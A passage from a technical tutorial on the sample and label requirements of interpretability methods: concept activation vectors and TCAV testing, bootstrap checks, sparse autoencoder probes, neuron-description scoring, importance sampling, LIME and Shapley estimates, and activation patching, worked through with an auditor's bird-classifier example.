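The proof also shows that the limit depends on the positives only through their number and the average of their activations. If we weight each random photograph by e^(**w**_∞ · **z**), where **z** is its activations, the weighted average of the random activations equals the plain average of the positives' activations, apart from a correction for the penalty. Adding random photographs therefore won't correct an error in the average of the 50 positives.

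For the difference of means, we can write down the whole error. If the positives are themselves a random sample, their average has a sampling error too, and the two errors add up:

expected squared error = tr(Σ₊)/n + tr(Σ₀)/N

Here tr(Σ₊) is the *trace* of the positives' covariance matrix, meaning the variances of all their activations added together, and tr(Σ₀) is the same for the random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau's formula has only the second term because they hold the positives fixed. The table shows both terms for equal traces, as multiples of the trace:

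| Positives (n) | Random examples (N) | Error from positives | Error from random examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.0200 | 0.0010 | 0.0210 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.0200 | 0.0001 | 0.0201 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| 190 | 10,000 | 0.0053 | 0.0001 | 0.0054 |

With 50 positives, raising the number of random photographs, N, from 100 to 10,000 removes only a third of the error. Adding 50 positives instead would have the same effect, though positives are much harder to find. If the positives resemble each other and have half the trace of the random examples, the larger N removes about half of the error. Once N is ten times n, the random examples contribute only a small part of the error, so the auditor has little reason to use more than about 1,900 of them with her 190 positives.

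The formula also gives a number of positives for a chosen angle. If D is the distance between the two true averages and random examples are plentiful, then

n ≈ tr(Σ₊) / (D² tan² θ)

The auditor can estimate the trace from a pilot sample by adding up the variances of the 768 activations over her positives. The squared distance between her two measured averages overestimates D² because it includes their sampling errors, so she subtracts the expected squared error.

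For the two round clouds, an angle of 35° with 140 photographs of each kind implies that tr(Σ₊)/D² is about 34. Even with unlimited random photographs, she would then need about 100 positives for an angle of 30°, 260 for 20° and 1,100 for 10°. Using all 190 positives in CUB would still give her an angle of about 23°.

In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of positives by drawing subsets of different sizes from each concept's examples, while choosing random examples the same way. With more positives, the directions and sensitivities became more stable in all four kinds of data. The TCAV scores stabilised less smoothly, again because of borderline inputs. These results agree with the first term of the error formula but don't establish its exact size, because large subsets of a small collection overlap.

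### What the usual significance test leaves out

Any set of images produces a direction, even a set chosen at random, so Kim and colleagues test for meaningless results. They typically train 500 directions, each with a new batch of random examples, and use a t-test to compare the 500 TCAV scores with 0.5. This can detect a direction whose scores vary widely with the choice of random examples. They report that the test removed some misleading results, such as a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra" at one layer.

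But their description of the test mentions new random examples for each run and not new positives. If the positives stay the same, more runs make the result more significant without testing the choice of positives. The test statistic for s runs is

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √s)

Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The p-value is 0.54 with 10 runs, 0.048 with 100 and about 0.00001 with 500. The average for a fixed set of positives will hardly ever be exactly 0.5, so with enough runs almost any concept becomes significant.

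This includes concepts that don't exist. Suppose an auditor picks 50 photographs at random, calls them a concept, and in each run computes the difference between their mean and the mean of 500 new random photographs. The fixed 50 contribute 1/50 of the trace to each vector's squared length and the new photographs contribute 1/500, so about 91% comes from the fixed 50. Directions from different runs therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.91. Their scores will be fairly consistent, and with enough runs the imaginary concept will probably pass.

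To test the choice of positives, the auditor can use a *bootstrap*, which imitates drawing new samples by resampling the one she has:

1. She draws n photographs from her n positives with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. She draws a new set of random photographs.
3. She computes the direction and its TCAV score, averaged over a few runs if single scores are noisy.
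4. She repeats this 1,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores as a confidence interval.

Suppose a researcher's t-test over 500 runs gives an average score of 0.62 and a p-value below 0.001, but her bootstrap interval runs from 0.44 to 0.78 (invented figures). The result is stable for these positive examples, but she can't rule out that another sample from the same source would have given a score below 0.5.

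The angles between the bootstrap directions and the original one show how well the positive examples fix the direction. These angles somewhat understate large errors. In the round-cloud example with plentiful random photographs, a true error of 35° would show up as about 30°.

If photographs of the same species resemble each other, she should resample whole species instead of single photographs. If she also wants the score to apply to rufous hummingbirds in general, and not only to her 60 photographs, she has to resample those 60 photographs as well. This is because a score of 0.8 from 60 photographs has a margin of error of about ten points even when the direction is known exactly.

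As a second check, she can draw many random sets of n photographs and compute a score for each as if it were a concept. A real concept's score should fall outside the range that contains nearly all of these scores. Neither check shows whether positives from a different dataset would give another direction, or whether this direction also contains other concepts that tend to occur with needle-shaped bills.

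### Which direction each method estimates

Running a thousand bootstrap repetitions at each of 12 layers means training 12,000 classifiers. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) avoids the training by subtracting the average of all the activations, positive and random, from the average of the positives. On average this was 46 times as fast as the SVM. With n positive and N random examples, the result is N/(n + N) times the difference between the positive and random means, so it is the same vector as the difference of means once both are scaled to length one.

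Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use linear regression to predict each activation from the concept label, whereas an ordinary probe predicts the concept from the activations. They call the regression slopes a *pattern-based* direction and prove that, for yes-or-no labels, it is again the difference of means.

Logistic regression estimates something else. If the random activations follow a bell curve with mean **μ₀** and covariance Σ₀, the limit in Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem works out as

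**w**_∞ = (Σ₀ + (λ/n) I)⁻¹ (**x̄** − **μ₀**)

where **x̄** is the average of the positives, λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. This is the difference of means multiplied by an inverse matrix, which turns the vector away from directions in which the activations vary a lot. With a very strong penalty the matrix has almost no effect on the direction, and logistic regression gives nearly the difference of means. Wenkmann and Garreau found that a stronger penalty made directions more stable. By this formula, it also changes which direction the probe estimates.

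The direction a classifier learns can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose one activation rises with both needle-shaped bills and bright backgrounds, and a second rises only with bright backgrounds. A good classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel out the brightness, so its weights are close to (1, −1). But adding a needle-shaped bill to a photograph changes only the first activation, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). The two directions are about 45° apart, and more labels would not remove this difference.

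Pahde and colleagues compared the methods on images where they could add or remove the concept. They stamped dates onto photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped the beaks or wings of computer-drawn birds. They took the change in activations between the two versions of an image as the true direction. In VGG16, an older image classifier, the pattern-based direction was closer to the true one at every layer they tested, while the SVM was better at separating images with and without the concept. A method can therefore classify images more accurately and still find a worse direction, even without sampling error.

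Pahde and colleagues also used the computer-drawn birds to test TCAV itself. Exactly one part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, defined each class, so the networks had to use it and the scores should have been far from 0.5. In two networks, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-based scores were as far from 0.5 as possible. The classifier-based scores were closer to 0.5, although most of the classifiers were over 90% accurate on new images. In a third network, ResNet18, all methods did equally well. Pahde and colleagues also ran a t-test over 500 redraws, but nearly all the scores passed regardless of method, so the test could not distinguish the better directions from the worse ones.

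The pattern-based direction also degraded less with fewer positives and with wrong labels. If a share q of the supposed positives are ordinary negatives, the expected difference of means is (1 − q) times the true one, so it is shorter but points the same way. Unnoticed needle-billed birds among the random photographs have the same effect. Estimating the direction of a shorter vector to within the same angle takes more examples.

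Other evidence suggests that the choice of method matters less. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the methods gave very similar directions, and Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same for FastCAV and the SVM. These findings may be compatible with those of Pahde and colleagues. Schmalwasser and colleagues used 60 positives and 60 random images in layers that can have over 100,000 dimensions. With so few examples, nearly all of them influence the SVM's boundary, and they provide little information about how the activations vary together. With more examples, the SVM can learn to cancel out factors such as brightness, and its direction may then move away from the difference of means.

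For the auditor's model, a vision transformer, the advantage of pattern-based directions is less clear. Pahde and colleagues trained networks that learnt to use the date stamp as a shortcut for diagnosing skin cancer, then used concept directions to train them not to use it. On images that all carried the stamp, VGG16 got 28% right before correction, 37% after correction with the logistic regression direction and 69% after correction with the pattern-based one. A vision transformer got 67%, 72% and 73%.

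Pahde and colleagues recommend classifiers for tasks that depend on detecting a concept. The auditor would therefore keep her probe for finding needle-billed birds and use the difference of means for TCAV scores and for deleting the concept. If the two directions give different TCAV scores and both bootstrap intervals are narrow, more photographs won't resolve the difference, because the two methods estimate different quantities.

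## Learning features first and labelling them afterwards

CUB has only 190 photographs of needle-shaped bills, but unlabelled bird photographs are plentiful. Some methods first train a network to learn candidate features from the activations of unlabelled photographs, then use a few labelled ones to find which feature, if any, corresponds to a needle-shaped bill.

Picking one feature from a fixed list can take far fewer labels than setting 769 weights. Suppose the list has 16,384 features, each either active or inactive on a given photograph, and the auditor picks the one that agrees best with her labels. If she assigned 20 labels by coin toss, about three features would be expected to agree with at least 18 of them. With 40 coin-toss labels, the expected number that agree with at least 36 is only 0.0015, so a feature that matches 90% of 40 real labels is almost certainly related to them.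 Even if the list were a hundred times as long, the expected number that agree with at least 45 of 50 coin-toss labels would be only 0.003.

All of this assumes that the list contains a feature for the bill.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

The SAE is a common way to produce such a list. Its encoder turns a photograph's activations **a** into a much longer vector **z** of feature values, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations as **â** = D**z** + **b**. Each column of the matrix D is the direction that belongs to one feature. For the bird model, **a** has 768 numbers and **z** might have 16,384. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average over many unlabelled photographs of

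‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so the SAE learns to describe each photograph with only a few of them. The second penalty also shrinks the values of features that should be active. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest features for each input, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature.

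This formula doesn't refer to bills. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the formula rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular structure is a separate goal. They describe two ways in which a concept can fail to get a feature of its own. In *splitting*, the concept is divided among several features, such as one for needle-shaped bills on hovering birds and another for those on perched birds. In *absorption*, a more specific feature replaces the concept's feature in some cases. For example, a feature for ruby-throated hummingbirds might activate on that species instead of the bill feature.

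More unlabelled data doesn't necessarily help. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data. In one series, using a hundred times as much data raised the score of a probe on the single best feature only from 0.719 to 0.735, while the measured rate of absorption rose from 0.11 to 0.34.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features reduce the number of labels a probe needs. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or a sentence is grammatical. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, and SAEs with about 16,000 to a million features.

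To fit an SAE probe, they followed these steps:

1. Run the language model on the training texts and take the activations at the last token of each.
2. Pass the activations through the SAE's encoder to get the feature values.
3. For each feature, subtract its average over the negative examples from its average over the positive ones, and keep the k features with the largest differences in either direction (k was usually 16 or 128).
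4. Train logistic regression on those k features, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

They compared SAE probes with five kinds of probe on the original activations, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks. For most comparisons, they chose the method with the best validation score, as a researcher might, and then measured it on test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

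With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the imagined researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions in which they expected SAEs to help:

- **Scarce labels:** 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples.
- **Imbalance:** 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95%.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.

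SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any setting. The researcher chose them for up to 40 tasks, but they did no better on the test data than the probes they replaced. For wrong labels, the study directly compared logistic regression on the activations with one SAE probe, because validation scores are unreliable when the validation labels are also wrong.

The team's first results, on about 60 tasks, had looked more promising. SAE probes seemed to have an advantage with fewer than about 100 training examples and with corrupted labels. Even in those results, SAE probes beat the ordinary probes only 35% of the time when there were fewer than 34 examples.

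Much of the SAE probes' apparent advantage on longer texts also disappears against a better baseline. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, the SAE probe won on 2.2% of tasks. An SAE probe that took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text won on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues added to the comparison an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

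The features also sometimes failed on new kinds of data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones. A probe that depends on such a feature has the same gaps, and more labelled English examples would not reveal them.

A ready-made feature did have an advantage where the labels were suspect. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample from a well-known grammar dataset. On those sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote more often than the trained probes did, probably because the feature existed before the labels and could not adapt to their mistakes. However, ordinary logistic regression also found many of the suspect sentences.

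The small number of labels needed to pick a feature did not lead to better probes. The coin-toss calculation assumes that one feature tracks the concept closely, but many of these tasks may have had no such feature. An SAE also loses some of the information in the activations, while a regularised probe on the full activations already does well with few examples if the concept is easy to read.

The experiments used language models, so SAEs may still help with some visual concepts. Among 2026 papers, the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues comes closest to a reply. They contrast these results with a more favourable study that compared SAE classifiers only with last-token baselines. They agree that stronger baselines matter, but say that attributing the whole disagreement to baselines would require matching the models, data, feature selection and classifiers. They also note that a reusable list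 of features can help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to label, which a comparison on predefined tasks doesn't measure.

Anyone who trains SAE probes on few labels should treat the choice of features as part of training. If the auditor picks the best of 16,384 features using all 280 training photographs and then cross-validates on the same photographs, the photographs held out in each fold have already influenced the choice. If the labels were coin tosses and the features were unrelated to one another, the best feature would still match about 62% of the labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by selecting features again within each training fold.

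### A guarantee when the variables are already known

An SAE isn't guaranteed to learn the right features. *Causal representation learning* aims for such a guarantee. It assumes that a few underlying variables, such as an object's position, colour and lighting, generate each image, and tries to recover them from unlabelled data. In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) calculated how many labels it then takes to match the recovered variables to concepts.

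Their guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The unlabelled stage has recovered the variables perfectly, except that they are in an unknown order and each may be on a different scale or transformed by some function.
- Each concept corresponds to exactly one recovered variable. (An extension allows groups of variables.)
- The recovered variables are only weakly correlated, with a limit of at most about 0.07.
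- A concept's label is a linear function of p numbers computed from its variable, plus random noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

For each concept, the method fits a linear regression from all d variables to the labels. Each variable has its own vector of coefficients. The regression uses the *group lasso*, which penalizes the sum of these vectors' lengths and tends to set the whole vector of an irrelevant variable to zero. The best match for the concept is the variable with the longest vector. If two concepts have the same best match, the method chooses the one-to-one assignment with the largest total length.

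The theorem says that, with a suitable penalty and a probability of at least 1 − δ/d, every variable's coefficients for a given concept are within E of their true values if

n ≥ 64c²σ² × (p + √(8p ln(d/δ)) + 8 ln(d/δ)) / E²

Here c is a constant that grows with the permitted correlation. Identifying the right variable requires E to be less than half the length of the true coefficient vector. The number of labels needed therefore rises with the square of the noise and falls with the square of the concept's strength, but grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

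Suppose there are 32 variables, each described by one number, with correlations of at most 1/28. If the true coefficient is 1, the noise is 0.5 and δ is 5%, the formula gives about 75,000 labels. With 3,200 variables, it gives about 124,000. The number of labels grows slowly with the number of variables, but the constants make the guarantee as impractical as the earlier worst-case bounds.

In experiments, the method needed far fewer labels. Fokkema and colleagues tested it on an artificial time series with ten variables and on computer-rendered objects that vary in position, rotation, colour and lighting. DMS-VAE, iVAE and CITRIS-VAE are methods for the unlabelled stage. The table gives the share of concepts that the linear version matched to the wrong variable, averaged over 50 runs.

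| Data and unlabelled method | 10 labels | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Time series, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Rendered objects, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Rendered objects, iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The quality of the unlabelled stage made more difference than any choice about the labels. On the time series, 20 labelled examples were enough when one method had learned the features, but 1,000 still left some errors when another had. The unlabelled stage also limited the results even when the variables were matched to the right concepts. With 10,000 labels, the matched variables explained 77% of the variation in the concepts after DMS-VAE and only 28% after iVAE.

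A small neural network trained to predict every concept from every variable matched variables to concepts about as well as the linear method did, but took around 100 times as much computing time. It also predicted the concepts better on the rendered objects. The linear method's main advantages are therefore its speed and its guarantee.

The auditor can't use that guarantee for CUB. Nobody knows the variables that generated those photographs, so she can't check whether a network has recovered them. A yes-or-no label for the bill also doesn't have Gaussian noise. If she used SAE features instead, recovery would be even less certain. In an artificial test that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 known features when it kept 20 per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. With real activations, she wouldn't know which setting was right.

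### What a description has to predict

Researchers also need labels to check their descriptions of features. The same methods apply to individual neurons, and most research so far has been on neurons.

Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) was an early automated method for describing neurons. It uses Broden, a dataset of images with labels for individual pixels. For each neuron, it marks the regions where activation is high and compares them with the regions labelled for each concept. The score is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one of them. If 30 pixels are in both and another 60 are in only one, the IoU is 30/90, or 0.33. The method describes the neuron with the highest-scoring concept, so it can find only concepts that somebody has already labelled.

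With newer methods, a language model can write the description, and a model can also check it. In 2023, Bills and colleagues gave a language model the description of a neuron, asked it to predict the neuron's activations on texts, and measured how well the predictions correlated with the true activations. For images, researchers can use SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase.

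Human raters usually look at the images that activate the neuron most strongly and judge whether the description fits. This measures *precision*, the share of images activating the neuron that show the concept, but not *recall*, the share of images showing the concept that activate the neuron. Suppose a feature in the bird model responds only to needle-shaped bills. Raters would give the description "bird" a perfect score because it fits all of the feature's strongest images, even though the feature is inactive on nearly all birds.

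In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) turned this problem into two tests for scoring methods. Each test changes the labels of a correct concept, and a good score should fall as a result. One test deletes half of the positive labels at random, which makes the description too narrow. The other adds as many wrong positive labels as there were correct ones, which makes it too broad. They use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity.

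Of 18 scoring methods, five clearly passed: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Scoring only the images that activate the neuron never detected the added labels. Accuracy failed both tests because most images neither activate a typical neuron nor show its concept.

AUROC did poorly with added labels too. Suppose a feature is active on exactly the photographs that show a needle-shaped bill, which are 1 in 1,000 of the total. If a description covers those photographs and an equal number of others, half of its predictions are wrong. The IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but the AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the extra photographs are a tiny share of the negatives.

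Several studies try to use fewer labels by mixing strongly activating images with random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with 25 of each, and it also failed to detect added labels reliably. If the description wrongly covers 1 in 1,000 images, there is only about a 2.5% chance that the 25 random images include one of them.

They also scored correct and incorrect descriptions of neurons whose concepts they knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer. Correlation averaged 0.88 on a scale where 1 means every correct description outscored every incorrect one. Judging only the active images scored 0.67, and correlation measured on the mixed sample scored 0.66.

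### A feature that is active on one image in 1,000

Suppose the auditor has an SAE feature described as "needle-shaped bill" and a general collection of 50,000 photographs. The feature is active on 50 of them. Unknown to her, 60 photographs in the collection show a needle-shaped bill, and the feature is active on 40 of those. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 67%.

If she labels 500 photographs at random, she will find on average 0.5 on which the feature is active and 0.6 with a needle-shaped bill, so she learns almost nothing about either number.

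Weighted sampling gives promising photographs a higher chance of selection and corrects for this afterwards. She could use SigLIP to score every photograph for "needle-shaped bill" and divide the collection into three groups. Each photograph she labels then stands for a number of others, equal to the size of its group divided by the number she labelled. These figures are invented:

| Group | Photographs | Labelled | Needle-shaped bills found | Each stands for | Estimated total |
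|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 50 | 50 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Feature inactive, high SigLIP score | 500 | 250 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Feature inactive, low SigLIP score | 49,450 | 200 | 0 | 247 | 0 |

With the same 500 labels, she now has the exact precision, 80%, and an estimated recall of 40/56, or 71%. The estimate is slightly too high because SigLIP gave low scores to four photographs with needle-shaped bills, and she didn't happen to label any of them.

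She should not put a narrow interval around that 71%. By the 3/n rule, finding none in 200 is consistent with up to 1.5% of the last group being positive, which would be about 740 photographs and would lower recall to 5%. Finding just one would have added 247 to the estimated total and cut the estimated recall to 13%. To rule out ten overlooked photographs in that group at 95% confidence, she would have to label about a quarter of it, roughly 12,800, without finding any. Weighted sampling works well if the model used to weight the sample rarely misses the concept, but it takes many more labels to show that it does.

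The general method, *importance sampling*, gives each image its own probability of selection. To estimate the average of a quantity h over a collection, you draw each image x with probability q(x), multiply h(x) by p(x)/q(x), and average the results. Here p(x) is the image's probability under uniform sampling. The estimate is correct on average if q is above zero wherever h is nonzero, and its error is smallest when q is proportional to p times the absolute value of h.

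*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the correlation between a neuron's activations and a concept. Here h is the product of the standardised activation and the standardised concept label. Because the labels are unknown in advance, the paper substitutes SigLIP's scores and adds a small constant so that every image has some chance of being drawn. This took about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach a similar error. Choosing images by activation alone saved fewer labels, but still many, so it is a reasonable fallback when no model like SigLIP can recognise the concept.

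### When raters make mistakes

In the example so far, every label is assumed to be right. The paid online raters in the crowd study mislabelled about 13% of images. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a single rater with that error rate who checked 1,000 photographs would mark about 130 ordinary ones as showing the concept, and most likely the one real example too.

A majority vote helps, but it treats rare and common concepts the same. Oikarinen and colleagues instead used Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. If the prior is π and each rater errs with probability η, then after m ratings, of which k are "yes",

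P(present) = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

With a prior of 1% and an error rate η of 13%, one "yes" raises the probability to only 6%. Two raise it to 31%, and three to 75%. If SigLIP gives the photograph a prior of 30%, one "yes" raises the probability to 74%. Using SigLIP's score as the prior cut the number of ratings needed by about another factor of five.

In tests on five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", the researchers could then estimate the correlation with an expected error of about 12%, using 90 images and two raters per image. The ratings cost $0.72 per description. The error was about 16% when they used a uniform prior instead of SigLIP's scores.

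They used this budget to compare five methods for describing neurons on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The best method, a version of Linear Explanations that also relies on SigLIP, had an average correlation of only 0.19. Using SigLIP in the evaluation might favour this method. The method also came first with the uniform prior, but that is only a partial check because they still used SigLIP to choose the images. The low correlations matter more to the auditor, because they mean that even the best single-concept descriptions account for little of a typical neuron's activity.

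The Bayes formula also assumes that raters make independent mistakes. If most of them can't tell a needle-shaped bill from a merely thin one, extra ratings will make the wrong answer look more certain. A few photographs labelled by an expert would reveal the shared mistake.

### Guarantees for the chosen description

A method that tries many descriptions and keeps the best one will overestimate its score, just as the auditor would if she reported the best of 12 layers. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out a limit on this error. If there are M candidate descriptions and the score is accuracy on n randomly drawn images, then with probability at least 1 − δ every measured score is within

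r = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

of its true value. The chosen description is then at most 2r worse than the best candidate.

Similar bounds hold for other scores, but n counts only some of the images. For precision, n is the number of images on which the neuron is active. For recall, it is the number that show the concept, and for IoU, the number that meet either condition or both. By this bound, the auditor needs 184 positive photographs to measure the recall of one description to within ten points with 95% confidence. If 1 in 1,000 photographs shows the concept, she needs about 184,000 random photographs to find that many. For 95% confidence that the estimates for 1,000 candidate descriptions are all that accurate, she needs about 530 positives for each. The bound assumes ordinary random sampling, so it doesn't apply directly to her weighted sample.

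Yan and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations. For a concept with a frequency of 0.001, estimates of recall and AUROC had much larger errors than estimates of precision and IoU. Accuracy had the smallest error in every setting, but it failed the tests for narrow and broad descriptions. The auditor should first rule out the scores that fail those tests, then compare how many labels the remaining scores need.

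Yan and colleagues test whether another sample of images would have produced a different description. They run the description method on 100 bootstrap samples of the images and add the most frequent descriptions to a set until it covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. If a neuron gets the same description in at least 95 runs, the set contains only that description. They also prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right description. The bound holds only if the right description is among the candidates and beats every other by a fixed margin, and the proof treats the runs as independent, although they all draw on the same images.

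In their tests on ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable and concrete descriptions than CLIP-Dissect, which uses an image-text model instead of human labels. But a stable description can still be wrong, since a method can make the same mistake on every sample. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a description weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. Tests with *hard negatives*, examples that resemble the concept without showing it, give stronger support. For the auditor, these would be photographs of birds with thin bills that are not needle-shaped, and a random sample is likely to contain too few of them.

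## Explanations that sample the model's own outputs

Probes, concept directions and feature descriptions all need people to mark which photographs show a concept. Other methods change an input, or the activations inside the network, and record the effect on the output. Each sample takes only a run of the model, so the auditor can collect thousands. Unlike a probe, these methods also test whether a change affects the output.

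### Hiding parts of a photograph

*Attribution* methods score each part of an input by its effect on the output. One of the most popular is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which dates from 2016. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe how it works for images:

1. Divide the photograph into d *superpixels*, small patches of similar colour.
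2. Make n altered copies. For each copy, toss a coin for every superpixel, and on tails fill that superpixel with its own average colour.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the output, such as the probability of "rufous hummingbird".
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which superpixels are still visible, with more weight on copies that resemble the original. A superpixel's coefficient is its score.

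LIME's standard software makes 1,000 altered copies of an image, and users usually look at the five superpixels with the highest scores. No one has to label the copies, but they are altered at random, so a second run produces different scores. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 altered copies each time, and listed the top five features of each run. Only three features appeared consistently in the top five.

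Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the scores settle on fixed values as n grows. If the output is a probability, the scores are within ε of those values with probability at least 1 − δ when n is at least of the order of

d⁷ × e^(4/ν²) × ln(8d/δ) / ε²

where ν controls how quickly a copy's weight falls as superpixels disappear. At the default ν of 0.25, the factor e^(4/ν²) alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. Like the worst-case bounds for probes, this guarantee is no help in choosing n.

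### Choosing the number of runs

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, offer a practical alternative. The auditor makes a small number S of copies, fits the regression, and measures how badly it predicts the model's output. The number of further copies she needs is then about

G = 4s² / (π̄ × (W/z)²) − S

Here s² is the average squared prediction error (weighted as in the regression), π̄ is the average weight of a copy, W is the margin she wants on either side of a score, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. W is half the width of the interval in the formula, although Slack and colleagues call it the width.

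Suppose a researcher starts with 200 copies of a hummingbird photograph divided into 20 superpixels and finds s² = 0.02 and π̄ = 0.5 (invented figures). For a margin of ±0.02, she needs about 1,540 copies in total, or 1,340 more. For ±0.01, she needs about 6,150 in total.

The number varies widely between images. Slack and colleagues estimated that pictures of a handwritten "4" needed between 200 and 5,000 further copies to reach their loosest target, and up to 20,000 for stricter ones. They also proposed choosing the copies whose outputs the regression predicts with the least certainty. With this method, the explanation for photographs of French bulldogs stabilised within a couple of hundred runs, compared with over 1,000 for random copies.

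The same reasoning applies to *Shapley values*. A superpixel's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output when superpixels are revealed one at a time in random order. To estimate it, the auditor hides every superpixel, then reveals them one at a time in a random order, running the model after each step. The change in output when the bill's superpixel appears is one sample, and she averages these samples over many orders. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, she needs (1.96 × 0.1/0.02)², or about 96, orders for a margin of ±0.02. With 20 superpixels, that is about 1,800 runs.

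KernelSHAP, a common alternative, estimates the same values with a weighted regression much like LIME's. Computing them exactly for an image with 20 superpixels would require running the model on roughly one million combinations, so KernelSHAP samples a small share of them. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) added confidence intervals and a way to detect when the estimates have converged. *SHAP@k* (2023) is for users who only need to identify the k features with the highest values.

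### Stable scores can still mislead

More runs bring a score closer to its limit, but the limit may not be what the auditor wants to know. If all copies have the same weight, LIME's score for a superpixel approaches

2 × (average output when the superpixel is visible − average output over all copies)

A needle-shaped bill is often evenly dark. If one superpixel covers exactly the bill, filling that superpixel with its average colour hardly changes the photograph. The score will be close to zero even if the model depends on the bill, and extra runs will only narrow the interval around zero. Garreau and Mardaoui point out this possibility. Filling the superpixel with the background colour would avoid the problem, though other superpixels might then look unnatural.

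Suppose instead that the model outputs 1 when the whole bill is visible and 0 otherwise, and that the superpixels cut the bill into three pieces. The output averages 1/4 over copies that show a given piece and 0 over copies that hide it, so LIME's score for each piece is 1/4. Each piece's Shapley value is 1/3, because the output rises only when the last piece is added, and each piece comes last in a third of the orderings. Hiding any one piece of the original photograph lowers the output by 1, and all three numbers are correct because each measures a different effect.

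Tests of these methods' accuracy have the same limitation. Slack and colleagues checked their 95% intervals against scores from the same kind of regression with 10,000 copies, which they treated as the true values. Between 88% and 98% of the intervals contained those scores, depending on the method and data.

LIME also explains one photograph at a time. To learn how much the bill matters for rufous hummingbirds in general, the auditor has to average over photographs, and somebody has to mark the bill in each. Suppose the bill's true score has a standard deviation of 0.15 across photographs. With 50 photographs and 100 copies of each, the average has a margin of error of ±0.043. Unlimited copies would only reduce this to ±0.042, while doubling the number of photographs would reduce it to ±0.030.

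### Swapping activations between paired inputs

*Activation patching* looks for the parts of a network that affect the output. It needs pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. For verb agreement, a pair might be "The book on the table" (the clean prompt) and "The books on the table" (the corrupted one). The researcher chooses a measure Δ, such as how strongly the model favours a singular verb over a plural one, and runs the model three times:

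1. Run it on the clean prompt and store all the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activations of one component with those from the clean run.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count letters, measures the share of the behaviour that the patch restores as

(Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

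If Δ is 0.6 on the clean prompt, −0.5 on the corrupted one and 0.05 after the patch, the patch has restored half of the behaviour.

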